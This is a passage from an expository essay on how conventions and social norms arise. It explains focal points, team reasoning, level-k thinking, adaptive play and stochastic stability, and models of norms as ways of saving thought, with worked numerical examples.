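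So salience, the quality of standing out, can help highly capable reasoners as well as limited ones. A reasoner who knew every building in New York would have more salient options to sort through, since one building is the tallest, another the oldest and a third the nearest to the centre of the city. To choose well, this reasoner would need to know which of these the other player was likely to notice. An accurate model of that player would help more than further steps of "I think that you think".

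Lewis treats precedent as one source of salience. In his example from Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone service cuts off a call after a fixed time. If both people redial, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody calls. The local convention was that the original caller redialled. Two people who have solved the problem this way before can each remember it and expect the other to remember it. The old solution stands out because they used it last time, and using it again gives them another precedent. Better memory can only help, although a precedent never fully settles what to do next. If the person who redialled last time was both the original caller and the older of the two, the precedent fits both "the caller redials" and "the older person redials", so the two people have to find the same resemblance natural to follow it in the same way.

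Margaret Gilbert argued that the fact that an option stands out doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to choose it. Ann may see that Grand Central is conspicuous and know that Bob sees it too, but she should go there only if he will. If she has observed that people generally go to conspicuous places, she can form an ordinary belief that Bob will go there, and her best reply is to go too. This gives her a good reason to follow an existing convention, but it doesn't explain why the first people went there, or why perfect best-repliers with no shared habits would ever start. Conventions might begin through chance and error rather than reasoning.

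### Asking what "we" should do

In team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, Ann first asks which combination of choices would be best for her and Bob together. If there is exactly one, she does her part in it, which means choosing High in Hi-Lo and hunting stag in the stag hunt. If both know that both reason like this, they avoid the circular reasoning, because neither begins by asking what to do given the other's choice. But both driving on the left is as good as both driving on the right, so team reasoners on an empty road would also need a focal point or a precedent.

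Bacharach thought that whether someone sees a situation as a problem for "us" is a matter of psychology. Someone who does pursues the team's payoff while allowing for the chance that the other person doesn't. This can leave them worse off in a social dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, the pair earns 6 in total if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. If the team's payoff is this total, such a team reasoner cooperates even when certain that the other will defect, and receives a payoff of 0.

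Sugden rejects that conclusion. In his version, people reason as a team only when everyone benefits and they have some assurance that the others will reason this way too. In his later work, an arrangement qualifies if each player does better than they could guarantee on their own, even if another arrangement would be better for everyone. In Hi-Lo, a player can guarantee an average of 10/11 by randomly choosing High with probability 1/11. If both choose Low, each gets 1, so that arrangement just qualifies. This version fits real conventions that are useful but not ideal, but it no longer singles out High.

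Susan Hurley argued that a theory of rational choice should say whether the individual or the group ought to act, since an individual can see that the group could bring about things she prefers. Gold and Colman doubt that someone could reason their way into asking the team's question like this. Rationality in the economist's sense is about achieving given goals, so somebody must first settle whose goals they are. As an analogy, they describe a person's life as a series of momentary selves whose preferences may differ. The momentary self chooses, yet most people don't conclude that only its goals count. Gold and Colman expect the best reasons for identifying with a group to come from morality. If they are right, an agent could become arbitrarily good at finding best replies without ever starting to think as part of a team. But an agent who already thought that way wouldn't have to stop as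 it became more capable.

### Coordinating because people think differently

Level-*k* reasoning breaks the circle without requiring players to think as a "we". If level 0 chooses at random in Hi-Lo, level 1 and every level above it choose High. Gold and Colman object that this treats level 0 as a fact of nature when the other player is really another reasoner. These players coordinate because the assumption about level 0 gives them the starting belief that a perfect best-replier lacks. Stopping early isn't the cause, since extra levels don't change their choice here, as in the stag hunt.

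Depth of reasoning matters more when the players have to do different things. Suppose two colleagues must present a joint project and can't talk beforehand. If exactly one prepares to lead, the leader gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both prepare to lead, or neither does, the presentation fails and both get 0. Economists call this game the battle of the sexes, and its structure is like that of a market with room for only one firm.

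A level-1 player expects a colleague who chooses at random, so leading is worth 2 on average and following 0.5, and the player leads. A level-2 player expects the colleague to lead, and so follows. A level-3 player expects the colleague to follow, and so leads, while a level-4 player follows. If 60 per cent of people are at levels 1 and 3 and the rest are at levels 2 and 4, one player leads and the other follows in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of random pairs.

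Perfect reasoners with no way to tell their roles apart do worse. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each leads with probability 4/5, which makes leading and following worth the same. They succeed 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of the time.

| How the colleagues choose | Pairs that succeed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reasons at the same level | 0% | 0 |
| Equilibrium in which both behave alike | 32% | 0.8 |
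| 60% at odd levels, 40% at even levels | 48% | 1.2 |
| A convention that the older colleague leads | 100% | 2.5 |

The level-*k* players do better than they would in equilibrium whenever between 20 and 80 per cent of them are at odd levels. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, conclude that such coordination is "an accidental (though statistically predictable) by-product" of rules of thumb that are not in equilibrium. The players are not trying to reach an equilibrium, but some happen to think one step further than their partners and accommodate them.

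Cognitive limits help here because people differ in how deeply they reason. If everyone in the example reasoned one level deeper, the leaders and followers would swap places and the success rate would stay at 48 per cent, but if everyone reasoned to the same depth, every presentation would fail. A convention about who leads does better than any mixture of levels, and neither colleague has a reason to break it, however deeply they reason.

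The model was meant to explain a result that puzzled Daniel Kahneman, who wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". In experiments where many people decide at once whether to enter a market of limited size, the number of entrants comes surprisingly close to the market's capacity, even on the first attempt. It comes closer than it would in the equilibrium where everyone enters with the same probability.

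Evidence from real firms is less clear. Avi Goldfarb and Botao Yang studied managers at 2,233 internet providers who had to decide in 1997 whether to offer faster modems. They used a cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-*k* in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels, and estimated an average depth of 2.67. According to the model, the more sophisticated managers expected more competition and were less likely to offer the modems, which slowed the technology's spread. But the model fitted the data no better than equilibrium with random error. Crawford and colleagues also acknowledge that simple level-*k* players respond too little to the stakes. In the example, they would behave identically if the leader's payoff rose from 4 to 400.

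Talking first should make this game easier. Crawford's *Let's talk it over* (2017) applies level-*k* thinking to players who exchange messages before the game. Its results partly support earlier theorists' assumptions about how players use language, but suggest that the players' "agreements" are not a full meeting of minds.

### Telling the explanations apart

Team reasoning and level-*k* both predict that players will choose High in Hi-Lo, so we need a different game to test between them. Suppose players each choose one of three options and get nothing unless their choices match. Matching pays 10 on two of the options and 9 on the third, and the options differ only in payoff.

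If level 0 chooses at random, a level-1 player expects 3.33 from either of the options worth 10 and 3 from the one worth 9, so picks one of the 10s. Every higher level does the same, and two such players match half the time and earn 5 on average. Team reasoners notice that they have no way to agree on which 10 to choose, so they both choose the 9 and earn 9 every time. A defender of level-*k* can reply that the 9 stands out because it differs from the other two options. If level 0 chooses it more than about 36 per cent of the time, level 1 and every higher level will choose it too.

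To judge that reply, experimenters need to know what people are drawn to before they think about matching. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, asked some participants to pick an item from a set, others to guess what a picker had chosen, and others to try to match a partner's choice. If people coordinate by level-*k* reasoning, those trying to match should choose what pickers favour or what guessers expect. Team reasoners might instead all choose something that few people would pick for its own sake, such as the one industrial town in a list of beach resorts.

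Bardsley and colleagues ran two experiments, the Amsterdam and Nottingham games, which *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) has since used with language models. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. From questionnaires, they concluded that how people reason depends on context. The same kind of people may think as a team in one setting and try to predict each other's instincts in another, so it is hard to treat either as a fixed limit on human reasoning.

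In the simpler version that remained, people treat their partner as choosing at random and make the best reply. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, tested this against team reasoning with new games in which the two theories predict different choices. The results did not fit the simpler version.

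## Do conventions that grow out of past play need simple-minded players?

Players who always choose the perfect best reply have no way to start a convention if they know nothing of each other's habits, but people who can see what others did last time can start one with very little reasoning. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, describes an experiment in which Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli showed pairs of people a picture of a face and asked each person to name it. Both people received a reward if their names matched and a small penalty if they didn't. Each trial had between 24 and 96 participants and lasted 25 rounds, and participants knew only the names their own partners had given. In a typical run where anyone could meet anyone, one name was well ahead by round 10 and had displaced all the others by round 24. Where people met only their four nearest neighbours on a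 ring, five names had each become established locally by round 10.

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviour spreads through populations like these. In its biological versions, players have fixed strategies, and those with successful strategies multiply. In the versions economists use to study conventions, players copy or best-reply to what others have done recently, and occasionally make a mistake. They don't know how the process works and don't try to steer it. Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, proved that such players can learn to coordinate without common knowledge. If the proof works only because the players are so simple, cleverer players might lose their conventions.

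### Adaptive play

Young's model, adaptive play, can be illustrated with the stag hunt from earlier. Two large groups of hunters, one from the east of a valley and one from the west, each send one hunter to every hunt. Beforehand, each hunter learns what the other side's hunters did on ten occasions, picked at random from the last forty. He assumes that his partner will hunt stag with the same probability as the hunters in this sample did, and makes the best reply. Stag is the better choice only if that probability is above 3/4, so he hunts stag if at least eight of the ten did, and hare otherwise.

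Suppose the record is mixed at first. Some hunters draw samples with eight or more stags and some don't, so behaviour stays mixed. Eventually, a run of similar samples leads both sides to do the same thing until it fills the record. From then on, every sample looks the same and everyone repeats what the others did. The valley now has a convention, although nobody has thought about what anyone else is thinking. The samples must be small compared with the record, because differences between samples break the deadlock.

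The first convention to form depends on luck. Young gives each hunter a small probability of ignoring the sample and acting at random, so no convention lasts forever. The hare convention can end only if eight hunters on one side hunt stag by mistake within the span of the record. A hunter on the other side can then draw a sample that makes stag the best reply. Three mistaken choices of hare are enough to end the stag convention. A hunter who samples all three switches to hare, his choice enters the record, and the rest can follow.

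Halving the error rate makes three mistakes together about 8 times rarer and eight mistakes together about 256 times rarer. As mistakes become rarer, the valley's hunters therefore spend a growing share of their time hunting hare, and that share approaches 100%. Theorists call an outcome stochastically stable if its share of the time does not shrink to zero as the error rate does. In this game only the hare convention is stochastically stable.

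*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) uses a similar model without sampling. In a village of 20 hunters, for example, each hunts once a season with each of the other 19. Each hunter makes the best reply to what the others did last season, but has a one per cent chance of doing the opposite by mistake. Five mistakes in the same season are enough to end a stag convention, while ending a hare convention takes sixteen. On average, a stag convention lasts about 730,000 seasons and a hare convention about 2 × 10^28.

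The villagers end up hunting hare because it is risk-dominant, even though everyone would get more from hunting stag. They never compare the two conventions, so the outcome depends only on how many mistakes it takes before the other action becomes the best reply.

The same arithmetic favours the better convention in other games, such as Hi-Lo. A player with a sample of ten past choices needs to see only one High to switch from Low to High, but ten Lows to switch back, so High prevails in the long run. A history of play with occasional mistakes therefore gives players a reason to expect High, which pure best-reply reasoning could not.

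Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, proved a more general result about games in which players get nothing unless they match. In the long run, players are most likely to follow conventions that are efficient and leave no group very dissatisfied, even though nobody in the model cares about fairness. His example is property in marriage. If one spouse owns everything, the owner gets 5 and the other gets 1; if they own it jointly, each gets 3; and if they disagree, they don't marry and get nothing. Suppose only husbands own property. Once more than a sixth of the men mistakenly offer to give theirs up, a woman does best to claim all of it. Joint ownership lasts until more than three-eighths of one sex mistakenly offer to give up their share, because people who already get 3 have less to gain by changing than people who get 1.

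When two conventions are equally good, such as driving on the left and driving on the right, mistakes are no more likely to lead people to one than to the other, and different places can keep different conventions for a long time. New South Wales and Victoria had different railway gauges until late in the twentieth century. Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, notes that every train between Sydney and Melbourne had to make a mechanical switch.

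### What counts as a mistake

The village calculation treats all mistakes as equally likely, and its conclusion depends on this. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that any outcome that could last for ever without mistakes can also be the long-run outcome with them, if the error rate varies in the right way from one situation to another.

Economists often interpret the mistakes as experiments, and Bergin and Lipman point out that people have little reason to experiment when they are already doing as well as they can. Stag hunters get the highest payoff in the game, but hare hunters might try stag in the hope that others will join them. If the hare hunters in the village try stag one season in ten, stag prevails in the long run provided contented stag hunters hunt hare by mistake less than about once in 2,200 seasons.

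Another common assumption is that people make a mistake less often when it loses them more points, which favors hunting hare. A villager who hunts hare while everyone else hunts stag loses 1 point, but one who hunts stag while everyone else hunts hare loses 3.

So it matters whether more capable players would make fewer mistakes or different ones. Better reasoners should slip less, since slips are failures of ability. But players can also experiment deliberately, and better reasoners might do this more often where they have the most to gain.

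### Thinking one step beyond the record

Adaptive players are level-1 reasoners, who expect others to go on as before. Real people sometimes reason further. In Rosemarie Nagel's guessing game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, say two-thirds. A level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33, a level-2 player expects others to guess 33 and guesses 22, and common knowledge of rationality leads to 0. Most of Nagel's players behaved like level 1 or level 2, and their guesses fell when they played again. Khan and Peeters (2012), in *Cognitive hierarchies in adaptive play*, think this happened because players applied the same few steps of reasoning to the previous round's average, since Nagel's data show no sign that they reasoned more deeply.

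In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Saez-Marti and Weibull (1998) gave some of Young's players one extra step of reasoning. In Young's model, a buyer and a seller each demand part of a pie. If the demands add up to no more than the whole pie, both get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Suppose the pie has ten slices, the convention is five each, and buyers sample 9 past demands while sellers sample 18.

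If some sellers demand six slices by mistake, a buyer who still asks for five gets nothing from them. Once the buyer's sample contains two of these demands, asking for five yields 3.9 slices on average, so the buyer asks for four instead. Sellers have larger samples and keep asking for five until they see four demands for six, so buyers give way more easily. If the pie can be divided finely and players value every slice equally, buyers get a third of it in the long run.

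Edoardo Gallo tested this effect of information in an experiment that Young's 2015 review describes. Six people bargained with a computerised seller over 17 units after learning some of the seller's past demands from their neighbours in a network. The six demanded about 10 per cent more when everyone had four neighbours than when five of them had only one.

Saez-Marti and Weibull's clever buyer looks at a sample of other buyers' past demands, works out how a seller would respond to them, and chooses her best demand against that response. Suppose two of the nine demands in her sample are for six. She predicts that sellers will settle for four, so she demands six. She is wrong, because sellers draw larger samples and would need to see four demands for six before settling for four. But her demand goes into the record, as do those of other clever buyers who reason the same way, and eventually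 sellers see enough demands for six to settle for four. In the long run, the buyers get half the pie instead of a third. If the sellers had been the clever ones, the buyers would still have got a third, because the sellers already had the larger samples.

Alexander Matros extended the analysis in 2003 to other two-player games, with equal sample sizes on both sides. Having some clever players in one group did not change the long-run outcome, though it could affect who did well. In matching pennies, the clever players made money on average, and the simple players in both groups lost money.

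Khan and Peeters allow players in both groups to reason to any depth. Once a group contains some level-2 players, adding deeper reasoners does not change which conventions survive, because every deeper prediction starts from a belief that some level-1 player is about to switch. If both groups contain clever players, the long-run outcome is the same as if both had equal samples.

Cleverness can also backfire. Khan and Peeters use an example of Young's that we can treat as a choice between two technical standards. If suppliers and customers both adopt the first, suppliers get 10 and customers get 7. If both adopt the second, suppliers get 9 and customers get 10. If they choose different standards, nobody gets anything. Suppose suppliers sample 20 past choices and customers sample 40. The table gives the smallest number of mistakes that can overturn each convention.

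| | First standard (10 for suppliers, 7 for customers) | Second standard (9 for suppliers, 10 for customers) |
|---|---|---|
| **Only simple players** | 11 | 10 |
| **Some clever suppliers** | 9 | 10 |

With only simple players, the first standard is harder to displace and wins in the long run. A clever supplier who sees nine suppliers in a sample of 20 using the second standard concludes that customers are about to switch, and switches before they do. Customers, who take larger samples, would not have switched until they saw 17. The clever suppliers bring about the change they predicted. All suppliers, including the clever ones, end up with a payoff of 9 instead of 10, while customers gain 3.

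The clever suppliers reason correctly, but they assume that customers know no more than the suppliers do. They needed a more accurate picture of what customers had seen, rather than more steps of reasoning, to avoid their loss. The damage is also limited to how the payoff is divided, since the two groups still coordinate and their combined payoff has risen from 17 to 19.

### The same long run at any depth

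Nax and Newton (2022), in *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, ask whether depth of reasoning affects what happens in the long run when players respond to everyone's current actions instead of a sample. Each period, every player has some chance of reconsidering their action. A level-1 player expects the others to repeat their current actions. A level-2 player expects them to make the best reply to the current actions, a level-3 player expects them to behave like level 2, and so on. Level 0 here means repeating the current action, rather than choosing at random or following some other fixed rule as in the earlier examples.

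Players usually choose the best reply to what they expect, and Nax and Newton use the logit rule for the exceptions. In the stag hunt, a player who expects a payoff of *S* from stag and *H* from hare chooses stag with probability

e^(*S*/η) / (e^(*S*/η) + e^(*H*/η)),

where η measures the amount of noise. As η shrinks, the player almost always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. If η is 0.5, a player who expects the other to hunt stag mistakenly hunts hare 12 per cent of the time, which costs 1 point. A player who expects the other to hunt hare mistakenly hunts stag, at a cost of 3 points, only 0.25 per cent of the time. A level-*k* player follows the same rule as a level-1 player, but with *S* and *H* calculated from a level-*k* prediction.

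Over short periods, an extra step of reasoning can prevent coordination. Suppose Alice is hunting stag and Bob is hunting hare. If both are level 1, they match as soon as one reconsiders and the other doesn't. If both are level 2, Alice keeps hunting stag because she expects Bob to switch to match her, and Bob keeps hunting hare because he expects Alice to switch. Without mistakes, they stay mismatched forever. Neither learns from the other's failure to switch, which is hard to believe of two clever people who keep meeting.

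Occasional mistakes get them out of this. Each level-2 player acts as if the other were about to match their own current action. A stag hunter who reconsiders therefore switches to hare by mistake 12 per cent of the time, while a hare hunter who reconsiders switches to stag by mistake 0.25 per cent of the time. Both drift towards hare, even though they are wrong about each other. The table shows how two players would divide their time in the long run if η is 0.5. For the level-1 pair, it also assumes that they seldom reconsider at the same moment.

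| | Both hunt stag | Mismatched | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two level-1 players** | 1.8% | 0.5% | 97.7% |
| **Two level-2 players** | 0.04% | 4.0% | 96.0% |

The level-2 pair is mismatched about eight times as often as the level-1 pair, but both pairs nearly always hunt hare. In this game, a level-3 player expects the other to keep the same action and so behaves like level 1, while a level-4 player behaves like level 2. Higher levels continue to alternate between these two behaviors.

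Nax and Newton's theorem covers generalized risk-dominant outcomes in games with any number of players and actions. Everyone choosing *A* is such an outcome if it meets a condition for every pair of situations in which each player chooses *A* in at least one of the two. Every player's total payoff from choosing *A* in both situations must be at least as high as their total from choosing the best alternative in each. In the stag hunt, if the other player hunts stag in one situation and hare in the other, hunting hare in both yields 3 + 3 = 6 and hunting stag in both yields 4 + 0 = 4. With two players and two actions, the condition is the same as ordinary risk dominance.

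If an outcome meets this condition, it is stochastically stable whatever the players' levels, and if it meets the condition strictly, it is the only stochastically stable outcome. Levels can differ between players and change at random from one period to the next. The result holds even for players who reason their way to a Nash equilibrium each period, in games where repeated best replies lead to one.

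The proof pairs situations so that every player chooses *A* in at least one of the two. If *A* is generalized risk-dominant, a player whose best reply in one situation is not *A* must have *A* as the best reply in the other. The predicted actions therefore form another such pair, and so do the predictions based on them, however many steps of reasoning the players take. In each pair the pull towards *A* is at least as strong as the pull away from it, so mistakes move the population towards *A* more easily than away from it, whether or not the predictions are correct.

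Players can also predict in other ways, such as by expecting everyone to choose the most popular option or to imitate a friend. But the proof fails if they expect everyone to choose the least popular option.

Nax and Newton apply the theorem to people choosing between two technologies, where some people have more influence than others. The population still settles on the risk-dominant technology in the long run, whatever the pattern of influence and however deeply anyone reasons. The result differs from Khan and Peeters's because Nax and Newton's model has no samples of different sizes for clever players to misread.

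### Mistakes, waiting times and dilemmas

These deep reasoners still need to make mistakes for hare to be the only stable outcome, and usually the mistakes that lose them more must be less likely. If all mistakes were equally likely, Alice and Bob at level 2 would slip from hare to stag as often as from stag to hare. They would spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations and be mismatched half the time. Nax and Newton acknowledge that hare is then no longer the only stable outcome for such a pair, though it can be again in larger networks. They cite several experiments in which people did make mistakes less often when the mistakes led to larger losses, so the assumption is reasonable for people. It would have to be tested for other kinds of reasoner, and Bergin and Lipman's example of contented stag hunters suggests how it might fail.

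The long run can also be too long to matter. If the villagers' error rate fell from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, a stag convention would last about 65 billion seasons on average instead of 730,000. More careful players would keep whichever convention they had inherited, good or bad, for longer than anyone could observe. Real norms sometimes change faster, usually after a long period of stability. Foot binding was the norm in China for centuries and disappeared almost entirely within a generation.

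The convention that survives may also be the poorer one. Deeper reasoning doesn't help the hunters escape it, because each further step is still a reply to what they expect others to do. They could escape by planning together, or if a few people set out to change what everyone expects. Young's review calls such people norm entrepreneurs and suggests that a village elder or religious leader might tip a small community into a new convention fairly quickly. The model leaves out this kind of forward-looking behaviour, which more capable players might do better. But prominent people also have the most to lose if the attempt fails, so they may be the least willing to try.

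The theorem that predicts a lasting convention in a coordination game also predicts lasting defection in the prisoner's dilemma, at every level of reasoning. Mutual defection easily passes the test for generalized risk dominance, because if the other player cooperates in one situation and defects in another, defecting yields 5 + 1 = 6 and cooperating yields 3 + 0 = 3. The result applies to players who best-reply to the other's expected action in the current round. It doesn't account for the threat of future retaliation, which makes cooperation possible in an endless game.

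### Does selection favour deeper reasoners?

So far, the players' levels of reasoning have been fixed in advance. If people copied whoever did well, or passed on their way of thinking to their children, deep reasoners might spread. Heller's short-sighted players survived because knowing too early when a game would end could lead to early betrayal. The reason depth might not spread is simpler in coordination games, where someone who always does the right thing out of habit earns as much as someone who works it out. Stahl (1993) wrote in *Evolution of Smartn Players* that "being right is just as good as being smart", a phrase that Nax and Newton quote.

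The joint presentation from the previous section, which pays a lone leader 4 and the follower 1, shows how this can work. Level-1 players lead and level-2 players follow. When a share *x* of the population is at level 1, level-1 players earn 4(1 − *x*) on average and level-2 players earn *x*. The two are equal when *x* is 80 per cent. If level 2 falls below 20 per cent of the population, its members earn more than level-1 players and it spreads again. A level-3 player leads just as a level-1 player does and earns the same, so selection favours neither.

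Selection also removes the benefit that this population got from thinking differently, because the mixture of depths that survives need not be the one that coordinates best. With 60 per cent of players at level 1, 48 per cent of pairs succeeded and the average payoff was 1.2. But level-1 players earned 1.6 and level-2 players only 0.6, so level 1 would spread until it reached 80 per cent. Only 32 per cent of pairs would then succeed, and everyone would average 0.8, the same as in the equilibrium where all behave alike.

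Mohlin's *Evolution of Theories of Mind* (2009, published in a journal in 2012) studied such competition more generally. Players face unfamiliar games. Each type of player models other people's thinking differently, and some players can partly observe an opponent's type. Under assumptions that Mohlin considers plausible, evolution leads to a mixture of relatively unsophisticated types, and it doesn't generally lead to Nash equilibrium in unfamiliar games. The shallow reasoning that experimenters find in people could therefore be a stable result of selection rather than a stage toward deeper reasoning.

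Nax and Newton report a 2016 result by Nikolaus Robalino and Arthur Robson that selection will usually eliminate players who ignore what others stand to gain, because those players can't judge what a move now will be worth once others have responded. A habit can replace a chain of reasoning as long as it leads to the same action, but it can less easily replace knowledge of what other people want when they and their circumstances keep changing.

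## Are norms a way of saving thought, and do they lapse when thought becomes cheap?

Drivers who keep right out of habit have more attention left for the road. Some theorists argue that norms exist because thinking is hard. If so, agents who find thinking easy should need them less. But the theories disagree about what makes thinking hard, and more capable reasoning would remove only some of the difficulties.

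### Rules for people who misjudge exceptions

Almost every rule has exceptions, so someone who never breaks a rule will sometimes do the wrong thing. Heiner (1983), in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, argued that rigid rules can still be the best policy for people who aren't competent enough for the problems they face. They miss some real exceptions and see others that aren't there, so they may do better if they never look for exceptions.

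Araki (1990), in *Reliability of Decision Making*, derives the condition for this from Heiner's later work. Take an action that a rule forbids, such as breaking a promise. Let π be the share of cases in which breaking it is right, *g* the gain from breaking it in those cases, and *l* the loss from breaking it in any other. Let *r* be the probability that the agent breaks a promise when that is right, and *w* the probability that the agent breaks one when it is wrong. Allowing exceptions then gains π*rg* on average and loses (1 − π)*wl*, so it pays only if

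*r*/*w* > *l*(1 − π) / (*g*π).

Heiner called this the reliability condition. If breaking a promise is right five times in a hundred, and the gain and the loss are both 1, the right-hand side is 19. Someone who recognises 90 per cent of the real exceptions, but also sees an exception in 10 per cent of ordinary cases, has a ratio of only 9. Out of a hundred promises, this person on average rightly breaks 4.5 and wrongly breaks 9.5, and would do better to keep them all.

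A better judge, who sees a false exception in only 4 per cent of ordinary cases, has a ratio of 22.5 and gains slightly by making exceptions. So Heiner's condition predicts that people drop rules as they become more competent, starting with those where exceptions are common and mistakes are harmless. If wrongly breaking a promise loses 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 190, and the agent must make fewer than one such mistake in about 211 ordinary cases. If only one case in a thousand is a real exception, the threshold is 999 even when the stakes are equal.

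### Advice that nobody can check

Heiner's rule-follower benefits from the rule. In *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism*, Simon (1990) tries to explain why people also follow norms that harm them. He starts from the fact that people learn most of what they know from others and can't check it. They avoid hot stoves without touching one and worry about cholesterol without reading the medical evidence. He calls people who readily learn this way docile, in the old sense of teachable.

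Docile people benefit greatly from the skills and manners they learn. But they can't easily tell which of society's lessons are good for them and which are good only for everyone else, so they accept both. Society can therefore teach them altruistic behaviour along with useful advice. Simon's examples of such behaviour include voting, charity and volunteer work.

He measures the benefit and the charge in offspring, because he wanted to show that altruism could survive even if natural selection acted only on individuals. Let *X* be the number of offspring a person has without any social learning or help from altruists, *d* the number added by docility and *c* the number given up through altruism. Each altruist contributes *b* offspring to the population at random, and a share *p* of the population is altruistic. Average offspring are then

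- *X* + *d* − *c* + *bp* for docile people, who are also the altruists;
- *X* + *bp* for selfish people, who accept no teaching.

Both types receive the same help, *bp*, so docile people have more offspring whenever *d* is greater than *c*. Society can ask for sacrifices as long as docile people gain more from its teaching than they lose by the sacrifices. Simon adds that a society with few altruists should ask for little at first, because each altruist gets little back from the others, and ask for more as their share grows.

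The argument depends on people being unable to separate the two kinds of advice. Simon acknowledges that the mechanism would work less well if people could separate them, or could pretend to behave properly without being caught. Suppose *X* is 2, *d* is 0.5, *c* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.6, and add a third type of person who learns everything useful but secretly leaves out the altruism. The table shows how many offspring one person of each type would have in two large populations.

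| | Everyone else accepts all advice | Everyone else leaves out the altruism |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts all advice** | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| **Leaves out the altruism** | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| **Accepts no advice** | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The first two types are in a social dilemma, because leaving out the altruism always gains a person 0.2 offspring, but a population that does so averages 2.5 offspring instead of 2.9. In Simon's model, the effort of checking advice keeps people from leaving the altruism out. Sorting the advice is worth doing only if it takes less than 0.2 offspring's worth of effort, in which case the altruists have fewer offspring than those who sort. As checking becomes easier, society could keep its altruists by asking for less altruism, but it would end up asking for almost none.

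This is the clearest case of a norm that survives because thinking takes effort, but it may persist even if thinking becomes easier. Simon notes that guilt and shame lead people to make sacrifices they recognise as sacrifices, and someone who feels guilty about free-riding still feels guilty after working out how much they would gain from it.

Better reasoners might also need less teaching, which would reduce *d*. In *Simon's Selection Theory*, Knudsen (2002) singles out as critical Simon's assumption that social organisations know better than individuals. He suggests a way to justify it within the model's terms. If *d* fell to 0.1 in the example while *c* stayed at 0.2, docile people would have fewer offspring than selfish ones, even if nobody could tell good advice from altruistic advice. But a society of better reasoners would also have more to teach, so *d* could rise instead.

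Secchi (2005), in *Altruism and Selfish Behavior*, objects instead to the model's implication that selfish people die out. When Secchi drops the evolutionary framework and makes the interactions slightly more complicated, selfish people persist alongside docile ones. That seems closer to real societies, which contain both. It also means that the altruism the model expects of docile people would have to survive among people who visibly don't practice it.

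### Norms that save thought without depending on its difficulty

A norm can save thought even if it would survive without doing so. Epstein (1999), in *Learning To Be Thoughtless*, observes that he never considers going to work naked or driving on the left. Earlier models of conventions, such as Young's, explained why people keep to a settled practice, but assumed that they sample others' behaviour as carefully once the practice is settled as they did before. Epstein built a computer model in which people also learn how much of others' behaviour to sample.

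The model has 190 agents in a ring, each of whom drives on the left or the right. An agent with a radius of five looks at five neighbours on each side. When its turn comes, the agent first adjusts its radius:

1. It compares the share of right-hand drivers within its present radius with the share one step further out. If they differ by more than five percentage points, it widens the radius by one.
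2. If they don't, it checks the share one step further in. If that is also about the same, it narrows the radius by one.
3. Otherwise it leaves the radius alone.

The agent then copies the majority within its new radius. Epstein calls these agents lazy statisticians because they take a bigger sample only when it might give them new information.

In the first of six runs, all agents start on the left with a sampling radius between 1 and 50. Widening or narrowing the sample never changes the result, so all the radii shrink to 1 and nobody changes side. In the second run, agents start on random sides. They soon form blocks of left-hand and right-hand drivers, with almost no sampling inside the blocks and a lot at the borders, where an agent's neighbours drive on different sides.

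In the third run, Epstein lets the blocks settle and then makes every agent choose at random for ten periods. A new pattern of blocks forms, and agents who had driven on one side without thinking now drive on the other, still without thinking. Epstein compares this to smoking on aeroplanes, which people once accepted and now reject with equally little thought.

In the next two runs, each agent has a 15 or 30 per cent chance of choosing at random on each turn. Small islands of one practice appear inside the other and later vanish, including one that lasts about 150 periods. In the last run everyone chooses at random all the time, but the agents still don't search as widely as they can, partly because of the five-point tolerance. If nine of the eighteen nearest neighbours drive on the right, counting two more can raise the share only from 50 to 55 per cent (eleven of twenty), too small a change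 to make the agent look further.

If looking around took no effort and every agent always sampled the whole ring, the first run would not change, because a sample of 189 neighbours gives the same result as a sample of two. In the second run, unless the ring was almost evenly split, every agent would see the same majority and join it, so a single convention would replace the separate blocks. The agents stop thinking because the convention has settled, and it stays settled when they start again. Effortless thinking would therefore reduce the variety of conventions in Epstein's model, but the agents would still have one.

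People may never have reasoned much about norms. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, propose that people usually decide by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. They borrow three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, and the answer to the third is what the person does: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

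In their example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, or that people are forbidden to eat apples, the likely continuation becomes that she eats the banana. She hasn't compared the payoffs of the two fruits. Bob's request applies only to this apple, while the prohibition affects what she does whenever there are apples around.

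Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative if a society has a general, customary way of encouraging it or discouraging its opposite. The behaviour itself can be arbitrary. They mention a bloody religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three, in which dissenters accepted persecution rather than change.

On this account, people can follow most norms without advanced reasoning about other minds. They lower their voices indoors without wondering what anyone will think. Leibo and colleagues say people use such reasoning only when a situation is unfamiliar, complicated and important enough to justify the effort. They quote a story by the philosopher Peter Railton about Martha, a traveller stranded in Tokyo who would like to see an old friend there. She has to think hard about whether an unexpected call would be welcome because she doesn't know the local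 norm.

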